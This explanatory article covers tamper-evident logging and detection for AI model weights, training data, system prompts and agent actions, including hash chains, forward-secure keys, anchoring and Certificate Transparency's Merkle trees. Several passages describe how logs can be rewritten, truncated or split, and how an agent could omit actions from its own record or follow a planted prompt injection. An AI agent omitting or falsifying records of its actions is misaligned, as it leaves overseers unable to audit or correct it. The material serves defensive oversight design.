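# Tamper-evident logging and real-time threat detection for AI model updates and data access

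## What a tamper-evident log and a detection system do

A log is a running record that preserves evidence of events in a computer system, such as who signed in, which program opened which file, and what changed. A log is tamper-evident if later changes, deletions or reorderings of its entries leave traces that a computation can find. Security teams usually also run a detection system, which reads the entries as they arrive, looks for suspicious ones, and tries to alert a person while acting on them still helps.

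A company that develops a language model keeps on its servers the model weights (the numbers learned in training that determine the model's behaviour), the training data, and a system prompt, which is the set of instructions the model receives before every conversation. Engineers read and change all three, as do automated agents, which are AI programs that work with little supervision on jobs such as cleaning data or preparing a release. A thief who copies the weights has the company's product, and someone who edits the system prompt can change how the model answers every customer without touching the weights. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes logging and analysing the use of high-level permissions as one way to catch such misuse, whether by authorised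 staff or by outsiders who have taken over their accounts.

If an engineer tries to replace the system prompt on a Saturday night, a permission check can prevent the change by refusing it or holding it until a colleague approves. If the change goes through, the log records it. Detection happens when a person or a program reads the entry and recognises that something is wrong. A company can easily have recording without detection if the entries go unread. The same mechanism can handle both prevention and recording. *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports that a check before each of an agent's actions adds a delay of single-digit milliseconds and produces tamper-evident records as a by-product.

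The same distinction applies to the log itself. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) set out to detect tampering because they judged it impractical to stop an operator from destroying or altering records in its own custody. Tamper-proof designs exist, and some send each event to storage that nobody can rewrite. In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025), who built a logging system called Nitro, describe such designs as slow, because the machine must wait for each write, and dependent on special hardware. Tamper-evident software needs fewer resources but gives weaker protection. It can reveal that an entry is missing but can't restore it, so the company also needs copies.

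### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short, fixed-length value computed from data. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, whether the input is a one-line system prompt or a weights file of several hundred gigabytes. Running it on the same file always gives the same value, but changing a single number in the weights gives a completely different one. Finding two different files with the same hash is infeasible, so the company can record a file's hash in its log and check years later whether the file on the server is still the one the entry describes. The comparison shows whether the file changed, but not what changed or whether the change was a good idea.

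A digital signature ties data to a key. The signer uses a private key, which is a long secret number, to compute a signature over the data (in practice, over the data's hash). Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce one. If the company's release server signs its entries, an attacker without the private key can't add a convincing entry in that server's name. If the attacker has stolen the key, the forged entry's signature will pass the check. Crosby and Wallach assume, as cryptographers usually do, that nobody can forge signatures or find two inputs with the same hash, but these assumptions don't cover a stolen key.

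### What an entry contains

Here are two invented entries from the company's log, with the hashes cut to a few characters.

| Field | Model update | Data read |
|---|---|---|
| Who | release engineer 3; release manager approved | data-cleaning agent, version 1.8, on behalf of data engineer 5 |
| What | replaced the production weights file | read records 1 to 40,000 of the training set |
| When | 12 May 2026, 09:14:07 UTC | 12 May 2026, 23:51:30 UTC |
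| From where | build server 2 | cloud machine 118 |
| Hash before | c07d… | 5be1… |
| Hash after | 88f3… | 5be1… |
| Outcome | succeeded | succeeded |

Most of these fields are older than language models. NIST asks that an audit record establish the type of event, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people or things associated with it. For AI systems, TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, a trade article for chief information security officers, adds the model version, its safety settings, and who changed the model and when. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) compiles what compliance guidance calls for in an agent's log entry, including the human who authorised the action and the result of any policy check. The same guidance calls for the system to write the record when the event happens rather than reconstruct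 it after the job is finished.

A log entry can have every field and still contain too little detail. For example, "Agent read training data" is nearly useless without the range of records. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) finds this gap in a draft internet standard for agent identity, whose minimum fields include the action the agent requested but not details such as the recipient of an email.

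The two hash fields can reveal unlogged changes, because each update's "before" should equal the previous update's "after". If the system prompt has one hash after Monday's update and a different one before Thursday's, somebody changed it in between without an entry. The check misses a person who swaps in a different prompt for an hour and then restores the old one, because the sequence stays intact. It also can't detect reads, including the theft of model weights, because reading a file doesn't change it. The hashes in the right-hand column would be identical even if a thief had copied the whole data set the night before.

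### Three adversaries

An outsider who breaks into a server often wants to take full control of it and then remove evidence of the break-in from the log. Zhao and colleagues designed Nitro for this situation. The early steps of the attack generate log entries before the attacker has control. Nitro immediately folds each entry into a cryptographic tag, a checksum that nobody can compute without a secret key, and then overwrites the key. An attacker who takes over a moment later finds only the next key, which can't be used to forge the tag for older entries. Some other logging tools queue entries first, and that short delay gives the attacker a chance to alter them. No scheme of this kind protects entries made after the takeover, because the attacker can then write anything to the log.

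An insider has valid access, so an engineer whose job includes loading the weights can load them to steal them, and the log entry looks like one for routine work. An outsider using the engineer's password leaves the same entry. The log's integrity is rarely the weak point unless the insider also runs the log, so NIST wants the staff who administer access controls to have no part in administering audit functions. Automated agents resemble insiders in that they hold real credentials, and by default an agent writes the only record of its own actions.

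The hardest adversary is the log's own operator, here the company. Suppose a court asks whether the company ever trained on a certain set of medical records. The company holds all the entries and the signing key, so it can delete the incriminating entries, recompute every hash and sign the result. The altered log will pass every check that relies on the log alone. The company can also keep two versions and show one to the court and the other to its customers (a split view). To expose either deception, someone outside the company needs an earlier log head, which is the latest hash at the time and commits to every entry up to that point. Depositing log heads with outsiders is called anchoring. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) applies this reasoning to CloudTrail, Amazon's cloud logging service, which provides integrity checks but requires trust in Amazon as operator, and that trust is not enough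 if Amazon is a party to the dispute.

### From entries to alerts

The usual detection system is a SIEM (security information and event management) system. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) describes a SIEM as collecting logs from many sources in one place, then comparing them with rules and a baseline of normal activity. Much of the work is making the sources comparable, since one device may write "src_ip" where another writes "sourceAddress", and their clocks may be set to different time zones. The company might write a rule that matches whenever an account reads the complete weights file from a machine outside the training cluster. A match raises an alert, and staff then triage it by deciding whether it is real, how serious it is and who must act. The rules need to be broad enough to catch intrusions without producing more false alarms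 than staff can handle. Central collection also makes it harder to erase evidence, because an intruder who wipes the log on one server still has to reach the central copy.

### Six questions to ask of a log

1. Has anyone altered or deleted entries?
2. Do the entries stand in their original order?
3. Is the record complete, with an entry for every event that should have one?
4. Is each entry accurate?
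5. Who acted?
6. Did anyone notice in time?

Cryptography makes it possible to check directly whether log entries have been altered or reordered. Each new log head depends on every entry before it, either because each entry's hash also covers the previous entry's hash (a hash chain) or because the hashes form a tree with a single value at the top (a Merkle tree). If someone changes one character in Monday's entry, or swaps it with Tuesday's, the recomputed head no longer matches the one an auditor saved on Wednesday.

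This works only if the auditor has a genuine, recent log head and somebody makes the comparison. An attacker who deletes the last hour of entries and puts back an hour-old head leaves a consistent log. Crosby and Wallach insist that every head must carry some chance of an audit, because an operator who knows that nobody will audit a particular head can tamper safely. The log also records the order in which entries reached it, which may differ from the order of the events if a server forwards its entries late.

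Zhao proves, for a simple model, that no check on a party's own log can establish that the log is complete. If two histories differ only in that an agent copied the model weights in one of them and didn't log it, both produce the same log, with the same hashes and signatures. A test that reads only the log therefore can't tell which history happened. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* includes detectable gaps in its definition of tamper-evident trails, which is right for entries that someone removed but wrong for events that were never logged.

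Zhao cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues on agent harnesses, the software that runs an agent. The experimenters injected 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash-chained log that the harness kept about itself flagged none of them, and a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. The test was small, but the results for omissions match what the argument predicts. The company needs a second log writer, such as a storage gateway that every read must pass through and whose log the agent can't alter.

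Entries also go missing for more ordinary reasons. When Zhao and colleagues put logging systems under heavy load, Nitro lost almost no data and the others lost between 31% and 98% of theirs. NIST accepts that an organisation may want to be able to log every file access but keep that logging switched off because it burdens the system. The Australian guidance gives the example of a firm that forwards logs from only 10 of its 12 directory servers (the machines that manage accounts and permissions), so its SIEM cannot detect events on the other two.

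A tamper-evident log preserves false entries as well as true ones, and Crosby and Wallach concede that their design cannot keep junk out. For example, an engineer can describe a serious change to the system prompt as a typo fix. The hash fields are harder to fake because anyone who has the file can recompute them, but a matching hash only identifies the weights and doesn't show how the model behaves. Agreement between records written by separate systems helps more. In a teaching case Zhao constructed, an agent's log, an authorization server and a mail gateway all record traces of the same email within four seconds, with the same recipient and attachment hash, so a forger would have to corrupt all three.

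A log entry identifies an account and a signature identifies a key, but neither establishes who used them. In the same teaching case, the gateway shows four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's log shows only three. The agent may have bypassed its log, the log may have dropped an entry, or a person may have been using the account, and the records aren't enough to determine which. Giving every person and agent a separate account would remove much of the doubt, but not all of it. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), still listed among its open questions how to make agents' logs verifiable and how to tie an agent's action back to a human authorisation. Even a well-documented approval shows that somebody approved, but not what that person understood.

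The mathematics behind a tamper-evident log does little to help anyone notice an attack in time, because an entry for the theft of the weights is as valid as an entry for last night's backup. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks organisations that deploy agents to set up tamper-evidence and also to run monitoring and alerting on the audit data. Under NIST's standard, a real-time alert arrives within seconds of detection, but an intrusion that matches no detection rule may never trigger one.

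## A hash-chained record of a language model's life cycle

Suppose a bank's chatbot recommends a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later judge unsuitable. The compliance team needs to know which version of the model was answering that day, which prompt template it used, who approved the release, and whether anyone has changed the configuration since. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, use this scenario to argue that such facts are usually scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. They propose a single record that covers the model from the choice of training data to daily operation, and they wrote a small open-source Python library to keep it. Both the design and its weaknesses are simple enough to work through by hand.

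### What goes into the record

Software writes most of the entries. During fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a narrower set of data), the training program calls a logging function at set points to record events such as `FineTuneStart`, `EpochEnd`, `Evaluation` and `CheckpointSaved`, along with the training settings and the latest scores. In the full design, deployment tools write `DeploymentCompleted` when a model goes live and `ServingConfigChanged` when somebody edits the prompt template or the safety filters. The server can log hashes of customers' requests and the model's responses instead of the text, which keeps most personal data out of the log.

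People write the rest through a command-line tool. An `Approval` authorises a dataset or a release. A `RiskWaiver` lets a team depart from a standard control under stated conditions. An `Attestation` is a signed-off statement, for instance that the company has a licence for the training data. All three include the person responsible, the reasons, and the model or dataset covered.

Keeping the approvals in the same sequence as the technical events is probably the most useful part of the proposal. An auditor can filter the record by model and see whether the approval came before the deployment. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that high-risk systems could require a matching approval before any deployment event. They also concede that the order of events doesn't establish cause, so the bank would still have to work out why the chatbot gave bad advice.

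Every entry has an identifier, a timestamp, the system and the actor, the event type, identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, and a free-form field for details. It also has two hashes, `prev_hash` and `curr_hash`, which identify log entries, unlike the "before" and "after" hashes in the earlier example entries, which identified a weights file or a dataset.

### Chaining the entries

The library keeps the log as a text file with one entry per line. For each new entry it computes

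$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

where $e_i$ is the content of entry $i$, $h_{i-1}$ is the hash of the entry before it, $\|$ means joining the two end to end, and $H$ is SHA-256. The first entry has no predecessor, so the library uses the fixed word "GENESIS" as $h_0$. Here is an invented log with four entries and shortened hashes.

| Entry | Event | Details | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
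| 1 | Dataset approved | customer transcripts, version 3 | GENESIS | 9a41… |
| 2 | Fine-tune | trained on customer transcripts, version 4 | 9a41… | 3be7… |
| 3 | Evaluation | 2.1% of test answers unsuitable | 3be7… | c508… |
| 4 | Deployment | released to all mortgage customers | c508… | 71d2… |

The log shows that the company approved version 3 of the data but an engineer mistakenly trained on version 4. Suppose the engineer later opens the log file and changes the "4" in entry two to a "3".

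An auditor runs the library's verifier, `verify_log`, which starts from "GENESIS" and recomputes each hash in order. Entry one gives 9a41…, which matches the file. Entry two now gives e06f…, but the file has 3be7…. The function returns "false" and reports the number of events it checked and entry two as the position of the first mismatch.

A more careful engineer would also replace entry two's stored hash with e06f… so that entry two passes the check. Entry three still has 3be7… as its previous hash, so the mismatch moves to entry three. Correcting that value changes entry three's own hash, which then no longer matches the previous hash stored in entry four. Deleting entry two or swapping it with entry three also breaks the links.

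The method works only if each entry produces exactly the same bytes every time it is hashed. The library writes its entries in JSON, a common text format, but two programs can write the same JSON data with the fields in a different order or the numbers in a different form. The hashes then differ even though nobody has tampered with the data. *Agent Flight Recorder* avoids these false alarms with a binary format that allows only one way to write each entry.

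### Where the plain chain fails

In the example, the engineer has only two more hashes to recompute. The log then ends in a new value, say 0d9c… instead of 71d2…, and `verify_log` returns "true". SHA-256 is public and involves no secret, so anyone who can write to the file can rebuild the chain from any point, and a script makes this about as easy for a very long log as for a short one.

It's even easier to delete entries from the end of the chain. If someone deletes entry four, the first three still form a valid chain, just as they did before the deployment.

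*BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) describes software that screens genome-editing plans written by AI agents and records its activity in a hash-chained log. The chain can detect accidental corruption and tampering by people without special privileges, but not a rewrite by someone who controls both the log and the verifier. The paper also notes that the chain can't reveal whether entries have been removed from the end of the log, because every prefix of a valid chain is itself valid.

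Ojewale and colleagues are less careful on this point. They write that an auditor can replay the chain to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the record, but that holds only if the auditor already knows how the log should end. Their paper lists signatures and outside anchoring as options for stronger deployments, but the library's store is just the chained file.

A test in *Agent Flight Recorder* shows the same pattern. The experimenters edited, deleted or reordered events at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The hash chain alone caught every reordering, nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed the edit and the deletion at the last event, which has no later event to expose a change. The 90% detection rate for edits and deletions therefore mostly reflects which positions the experimenters picked. When they instead recorded a second, internally valid version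 of the history, the chain caught none of the ten attempts.

### Adding a secret key

The simplest fix is to replace the ordinary hash with a message authentication code (MAC), a checksum computed with a secret key, of the kind Nitro uses. The engineer can still edit entry two but can't produce the matching checksums. Ali and colleagues' software supports this option, which they describe as protection against an attacker who can write to the log but doesn't have the key.

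So the key has to be somewhere the attacker can't reach. By default, though, the same software keeps the key that signs its approval documents in the screening program's process. Ali and colleagues say that a real deployment would need to keep the key elsewhere, such as in a dedicated hardware module, and have a party that can't sign do the checking.

A key alone doesn't reveal truncation, since the checksums on the remaining entries are still valid. It also does little to convince outsiders. Anyone who can check a MAC can also create one, so the auditor has to be trusted not to forge entries. Digital signatures solve that problem, but they don't stop a company from re-signing a history it has rewritten.

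### Keys that the machine erases

An intruder who takes over the logging server gets any key stored there, so Nitro overwrites each key after use. Schneier and Kelsey had worked out this idea long before in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* and published a journal version in 1999 as *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*.

The logging server and a trusted machine elsewhere begin by sharing a secret key, $A_1$. For each entry, the server does three things:

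1. It extends the hash chain to cover the new entry.
2. It uses the current key, $A_i$, to compute a MAC over the new chain value.
3. It computes the next key, $A_{i+1} = H(A_i)$, and permanently erases $A_i$.

If an intruder takes over after entry four of the example, the only key on the server is $A_5$. Forging entry two requires $A_2$, and nobody can run the hash function backwards to get it. The trusted machine still has $A_1$, so it can derive all the later keys and check every entry. The cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee formally defined this property, which they called forward integrity. It means that an attacker who breaks in today can't change yesterday's entries without detection.

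The scheme assumes that the server erases each key, including any copies left in memory. It also assumes that the trusted machine protects the first key and that the server eventually sends that machine the log. An intruder who arrives before the server has replaced the current key can still forge the latest entry. Whoever holds $A_1$ can compute every later key, so if the company runs both machines, the scheme protects it from intruders but doesn't stop it from altering the log before showing it to a court or a customer.

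An intruder who deletes entries three and four can't write a new entry three, because $A_3$ is gone, but can leave the log ending at entry two. To make this truncation detectable, Schneier and Kelsey have the server finish each log with a closing entry and then erase the key. The intruder can't forge a closing entry at an earlier point, so a log without one is suspicious. However, a server that crashes also leaves a log without a closing entry.

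Zhao and colleagues point out that KennyLoggings, an earlier system for operating-system logs, stores a readable checksum next to every entry, so an intruder can delete the recent entries and present an older checksum as the current one. Nitro instead keeps one running checksum for all entries and periodically saves an encrypted copy, which the intruder can't decrypt to match a shortened log. The saved copies also help an auditor work out how much of a damaged log is still intact. QuickLog2, another earlier system, has only one checksum for a whole batch, so a failed check doesn't show which entry changed.

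### Separate storage and anchoring

Schneier and Kelsey note that none of this would be necessary if the server always had a fast, reliable connection to the trusted machine, because it could send each entry as it was written. They describe their method as a trade-off in which the server should send its log more often if you expect more frequent break-ins.

They also point out that preventing deletion requires hardware that doesn't allow overwriting, such as recordable CDs or paper printouts. HardLog, a more recent system of this kind, uses an external device for operating-system logs. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the server compute the checksum immediately and that the entry reach the device within a fixed delay, so the server doesn't have to wait for every write.

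A separate copy is independent only to the extent that different people run it. If the engineer in the example also administers the backup server, the same person can edit both copies.

Anchoring requires much less storage, because the company deposits only the log head and the entry count with an outsider. On the day of the deployment, it might send an auditor the message "4 entries, 71d2…". A month later the log may have 60 entries and a different head, so the auditor needs the count to know to check the hash of entry four. If that hash is now 0d9c…, somebody has rewritten the log, and if the log has only three entries, somebody has deleted entries. Ali and colleagues' verifier accepts both a head and a count. Yağız, Horasan and Yurttakal (2026), in *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments*, recommend the same approach for logs from small connected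 devices.

This works if the company deposits the head before anyone tampers with the log and can't later replace the deposited value. A deposit doesn't protect entries written after it. *Agent Flight Recorder* calls the period since the last deposit the compromise window and estimates the cost of shortening it. Its system stores log heads on a public blockchain, and the estimate assumes a log of 100,000 events arriving at one per second.

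| Events per deposit | Compromise window | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a cheaper secondary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

The experimenters measured the computation on a test network but assumed the prices, so the dollar amounts are only illustrative. The roughly 3,000-fold difference between the two networks matters more than the exact prices.

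Instead of a blockchain, a company could use a timestamping service or a public log, which may be cheaper and simpler. *Agent Flight Recorder* argues for a blockchain only when the parties to a dispute haven't agreed in advance on whom to trust. The blockchain holds only the heads, so if the company loses the entries or refuses to hand them over, the outsider can prove that a log existed but not what was in it.

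Many projects leave anchoring to the user. Ali and colleagues provide a place in their code to connect an outside store but don't operate one.

### The gap between an event and its record

All of these repairs protect entries that already exist. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) examines the moment before an entry is written. Beshane's program, RuntimeGuard-AI, checks each request to an AI system against a policy and records the decision. If it lets an approved request go ahead before recording the decision, and the power fails in between, the action has happened but there is no record of it. The program can avoid this by waiting for the record before it answers, but every request then takes longer, and no cryptographic technique removes that trade-off.

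An entry written to a file can still be lost in a crash, because the operating system may hold the data in memory for a while. To prevent this, the program has to request that the system write the data to the storage device, then wait for confirmation. This step is called synchronisation.

RuntimeGuard-AI lets the user choose between a buffered mode, which doesn't wait for synchronisation, and two modes that synchronise after every record. In every mode, the caller gets a signed receipt that includes whether synchronisation finished. The receipts also help against truncation, because a caller who has kept one can demand the matching entry from the operator.

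Beshane measured the overhead on one Apple M4 Pro computer, running 1,000 requests 20 times for each combination of settings. The results below are for four parallel workers and 2,048-byte prompts.

| Mode | Median time per request | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Policy check only, no record | 0.9 microseconds | 1,717,597 |
| Buffered record | 142 microseconds | 27,193 |
| Synchronised record | 16 milliseconds | about 242 |

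Synchronising every record made the system more than 100 times slower than buffering. Adding workers didn't help, because the program writes records one at a time to keep them in order. Going from one worker to eight raised the median wait from about 4 milliseconds to 32, while the total stayed near 243 requests per second. These numbers may be quite different on other storage devices. Beshane says that an earlier paper on the same project reported performance that the released prototype didn't reproduce.

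The 16-millisecond delay hardly matters for most of the events in Ojewale and colleagues' record, since a company might approve a dataset or deploy a model only a few times a day. It could matter for records of individual customer requests, because a busy chatbot could easily produce more than 242 a second. A sensible compromise would be to synchronise the records of approvals and deployments and buffer the rest.

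A log can also be tamper-evident without being durable. Nitro leaves entries in memory for about a second after computing their checksums. An intruder can't alter them unnoticed during that time, but a power failure would erase them.

Even with a synchronised record, Beshane's design doesn't protect against an attacker with full control who replaces the code, keys and logs together, or against someone who restores an older but valid copy of the whole log directory. The program can detect a gap in the middle of the log, because it numbers its records and, after a restart, won't open a log with a missing number. If a write fails, it stops completely instead of skipping ahead.

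### Records of what an agent did

A life-cycle record might contain a single entry for the deployment of an agent that goes on to take thousands of actions. *Agent Flight Recorder* proposes a more detailed entry for each of these, with eight parts:

- the action the model proposed
- the automatic safety checks and their verdicts
- any human approval, including what the approver saw on the screen
- the command that actually ran
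- the result
- the documents and other information the agent had used
- the versions of the software involved
- any other agent that had delegated the task

The record has separate fields for the proposed action and the command that ran, so an investigator can see whether they differ. It omits the model's written reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because some model providers may forbid customers to log it.

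To test whether this structure helps in an investigation, the experimenters planted a prompt injection (an instruction hidden in a document that an agent reads and then obeys) and searched the log for the safety check on the resulting action. A text search of an ordinary log returned 79 entries, of which one was relevant. A search of the structured fields returned only the relevant one. This advantage comes from the structure of the entries, not the hashes, and would probably be smaller in practice because the experimenters wrote both the scenario and the queries and compared their system with a very basic log.

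*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) describes PunkGo, a system for agents that run on a person's own computer. Agents have to submit their actions to a central program, which checks permissions and records what happens. An agent therefore can't leave an action out of the log unless it can bypass that program. PunkGo handled about 400 actions a second, with a median delay of less than 1.3 milliseconds.

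Zhang says that someone with full administrative access can stop the program, edit the stored data and rebuild the log. On a personal computer, that person is usually the owner. Owners can therefore use the log to see what their agents did, but it isn't strong evidence for anyone who doesn't trust the owner.

### What tamper evidence costs

Hashing itself adds little overhead for agents. The complete *Agent Flight Recorder* system took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for a plain log. These are medians from 30 runs with artificial workloads of 10,000 events. A replay of 38 events from real coding agents showed a smaller increase, of about 14 microseconds. Given Beshane's results, 48 microseconds is probably too short to include synchronisation with a storage device, so writing a record that survives a crash probably takes longer.

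Operating-system logs are much more demanding, because a busy server generates an entry every time a program opens a file or a network connection. Zhao and colleagues ran each test 30 times on virtual machines with 36 processor cores. The heaviest tests included a simulated mail server and the compilation of the Linux kernel. They measured overhead as the extra processor time that logging added, which ranged from 16% to 895% for QuickLog2. Nitro improved on existing systems by a factor of 10 to 25 in the heaviest tests and 2 to 10 in more ordinary ones, such as web browsing.

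The slowdown came from the rest of the logging system as well as the cryptography. When Zhao and colleagues added Nitro's cryptographic method to eAudit, a fast logger without tamper evidence, its data loss rose from at most 5% to between 10% and 52%. Nitro avoids most of these losses through other design changes. It gives each processor core its own key, so the cores don't have to wait for one another, and it makes the entries much smaller. In the mail-server test, entries averaged 24 bytes, compared with 850 for the standard Linux logger.

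Some of the other figures in this literature are less informative than they appear. Yağız and colleagues report perfect detection of tampering when they corrupted between 1% and 50% of a log. The mathematics practically guarantees that result given a safe copy of the log head, so the experiment tests whether the code works. That test was useful here because an earlier version of their evaluation counted each altered entry twice and produced accuracy scores above 100%.

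To confirm that an old entry belongs to a plain hash chain, an auditor must recompute every hash from that entry to the end. Maniatis and Baker raise this problem in *Authenticated Append-only Skip Lists* for logs where the entry of interest may be years old, with billions of entries after it. Schneier and Kelsey's scheme has a similar drawback, since the trusted machine must derive all the earlier keys before it can check a later entry. This work is manageable for a life-cycle record with a few thousand entries, but it becomes a serious obstacle when many outsiders each want to check a few entries in a very large log. Designers use Merkle trees for that purpose because they need only a handful of hashes per check.

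## Certificate Transparency and the Merkle tree

Certificate Transparency (CT) is a system of public logs, built on Merkle trees, that record website certificates. A certificate is a file in which a certificate authority (CA) vouches that a public key belongs to a particular site. The browser checks the CA's signature on the certificate, then uses the key to set up an encrypted connection. Browsers trust hundreds of CAs, and almost any of them can issue a certificate for any site. In July 2011 an intruder obtained a valid certificate for google.com from the Dutch CA DigiNotar. The fraud came to light only on 28 August, when somebody detected large-scale interception of users' traffic in Iran (Dowling, Günther and colleagues, 2016, *Secure Logging Schemes and Certificate Transparency*). Google engineers responded with a system in which CAs submit their certificates to public logs and site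 owners search the logs for certificates they never requested. Laurie, Langley and Kasper published the specification, *Certificate Transparency* (2013), usually called RFC 6962. Chrome now rejects a public certificate unless it comes with signed receipts from at least two logs, or three if the certificate is valid for more than 180 days. The receipts must come from at least two different log operators.

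A site owner is in much the same position as a court or customer that has to rely on an AI company's log. Someone else runs the certificate log, which may hold a billion entries, and the site owner cares about only a handful of them.

### Building the tree

A Merkle tree starts with a hash of each entry and combines the hashes in pairs until only one is left. RFC 6962 uses SHA-256 and has two rules. The hash of a single entry $E$, known as a leaf hash, is

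$$M(E) = H(\texttt{0x00} \,\|\, E)$$

For a list of $n$ entries, let $s$ be the largest power of two smaller than $n$. Split the list after the first $s$ entries, work out the hash of each part by the same rules, and combine them:

$$M(E_0,\dots,E_{n-1}) = H(\texttt{0x01} \,\|\, M(E_0,\dots,E_{s-1}) \,\|\, M(E_s,\dots,E_{n-1}))$$

The specification works through a tree with seven entries. The diagram below keeps its letters for the hashes.

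```
                root
              /       \
          k               l
        /   \           /   \
      g       h       i       j
     / \     / \     / \      |
    a   b   c   d   e   f     |
    |   |   |   |   |   |     |
    E0  E1  E2  E3  E4  E5    E6
```

The largest power of two below seven is four, so k covers the first four entries and l covers the other three. Those three split into a pair and a single entry, E6, whose leaf hash, j, goes directly next to i. The log's operator signs the root together with the number of entries and the time to produce the log head.

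The single-byte prefixes 0x00 and 0x01 distinguish leaves from inner nodes. Without them, k would be the hash of the 64-byte string $g \| h$. A dishonest operator could present that string as an entry, and its leaf hash would be k. A log with two such fake entries would have the same root as the real log with seven, so the root would no longer identify a single history. With the prefixes, the fake entry hashes to $H(\texttt{0x00} \| g \| h)$, which doesn't match k.

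### Checking that an entry is in the log

Suppose the operator tells you that your certificate is E3. You have the certificate and the signed head, and the operator sends you an inclusion proof consisting of three hashes: c, g and l. You then do four calculations:

1. Hash the certificate with the leaf prefix to get d.
2. Combine c and d to get h.
3. Combine g and h to get k.
4. Combine k and l to get the root.

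The certificate's position determines whether each supplied hash goes on the left or the right. If your result equals the root in the signed head, the certificate is in the tree, and you can check this without seeing the other six certificates. An operator who had left the certificate out would have to invent values of c, g and l that lead to the same root, which would require finding two inputs with the same hash.

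### Checking that the log has only grown

Suppose you saved the head when the log had three entries. The root was then $H(\texttt{0x01} \| g \| c)$, because the first two entries form a pair and E2 was on its own. The root for seven entries is a different value, so you learn nothing by comparing the two directly. The consistency proof consists of c, d, g and l, and you use it twice.

First you combine g and c and compare the result with the root you saved. Then you combine c and d to get h, g and h to get k, and k and l to get the new root, which you compare with the root in the latest head. Both calculations use the same g and c, which together determine the first three entries. If the operator had altered E1 after you saved the first root, g would have changed, and no single value of g could produce both roots.

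Some consistency proofs are even shorter. The proof from four entries to seven needs only l, because the old root was k, which you already have. Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures* emphasises that you need to have kept the old head. Otherwise the operator could recompute the whole tree around an altered entry, as the engineer did with the hash chain in the bank example.

### Proofs for 80 million entries

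An inclusion proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and doubling the number of entries adds only one level. For $n$ entries, the proof therefore has at most $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ hashes, and a consistency proof has at most one more.

| Entries | Most hashes in an inclusion proof | Size at 32 bytes per hash |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 96 bytes |
| 1,000 | 10 | 320 bytes |
| 80 million | 27 | 864 bytes |
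| 1 billion | 30 | 960 bytes |

The CT tree is nearly the same as the "history tree" that Crosby and Wallach proposed in 2009, and differs only in how it handles incomplete trees. Merkle trees had long been used to authenticate fixed collections of data. Crosby and Wallach worked out how to prove that two versions of a growing tree are consistent over their shared history. Once a branch is full, its hash never changes, so their server can store the hash permanently, even on write-once media, and reuse it in later proofs.

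They tested a prototype on 80 million events from ordinary system logs. A proof for a randomly chosen event took about 3 KB, compared with roughly 800 MB for a hash chain, where the auditor would need 40 million hashes on average. Their proofs are longer than the 864 bytes in the table partly because they also include the path to the newest entry. The prototype handled 1,750 events a second on one processor core, or 10,500 if signing was done elsewhere. Signing therefore used about five-sixths of the processor's time, and the tree took fairly little.

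A hash chain is still faster for adding entries. Crosby and Wallach argue that this advantage disappears as soon as anyone audits the log, so any fair comparison has to include auditing.

They also describe an extension that CT doesn't use but that would suit a log of access to model weights. Each node of the tree carries a label summarising the entries below it, such as the largest payment in that part of a bank's log, and the hashes cover the labels too. An auditor can then ask for every payment above a certain amount and get a proof that the server hasn't left any out. An AI company could label each read of the weights in the same way. The proof covers only events logged with the right label.

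### What the browser leaves to others

A browser could demand an inclusion proof for every certificate, but no major browser does. Treitz (2026) checked their policies in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* and attributes this to efficiency and privacy, since asking a log about a certificate reveals which site the user is visiting. Browsers instead accept the log's receipt, called a signed certificate timestamp. In the original design, this receipt is only the log operator's promise to add the certificate to the tree within a fixed period, usually 24 hours. The CA embeds the promise in the certificate.

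Other parties have to check whether operators keep these promises. Auditors ask for inclusion and consistency proofs. Monitors download all new entries, recompute the root, and search for certificates that shouldn't exist. Anyone can run a monitor, and many site owners pay a service to do it. The service can list every certificate for a site, but only the owner knows which ones are legitimate.

Monitoring can catch problem certificates quickly. On 14 September 2015 Thawte, a CA belonging to Symantec, issued certificates for two Google subdomains that Google hadn't requested. Google employees found them by 17 September, and Dowling and colleagues report that the certificates were revoked immediately. Facebook's security team also found two certificates that broke the company's rules, and got them revoked within hours.

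### Split views, gossip and witnesses

A dishonest log operator can keep two trees: one with a fraudulent certificate for a bank, which it shows to the victim's computer, and one without that certificate, which it shows to monitors. Both trees give valid inclusion proofs, and each is consistent with its own earlier heads, so nobody who sees only one tree can detect this "split view". Anyone who obtained signed heads from both trees with the same number of entries but different roots could expose it.

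The original solution was gossip, in which browsers, monitors and auditors exchange the heads they have received. This has proved difficult in practice. Browsers have no standard way to contact one another, and engineers have abandoned a scheme for relaying heads through websites. Treitz also finds that gossip can identify a dishonest log operator but not a dishonest CA, because a head contains no certificate to examine.

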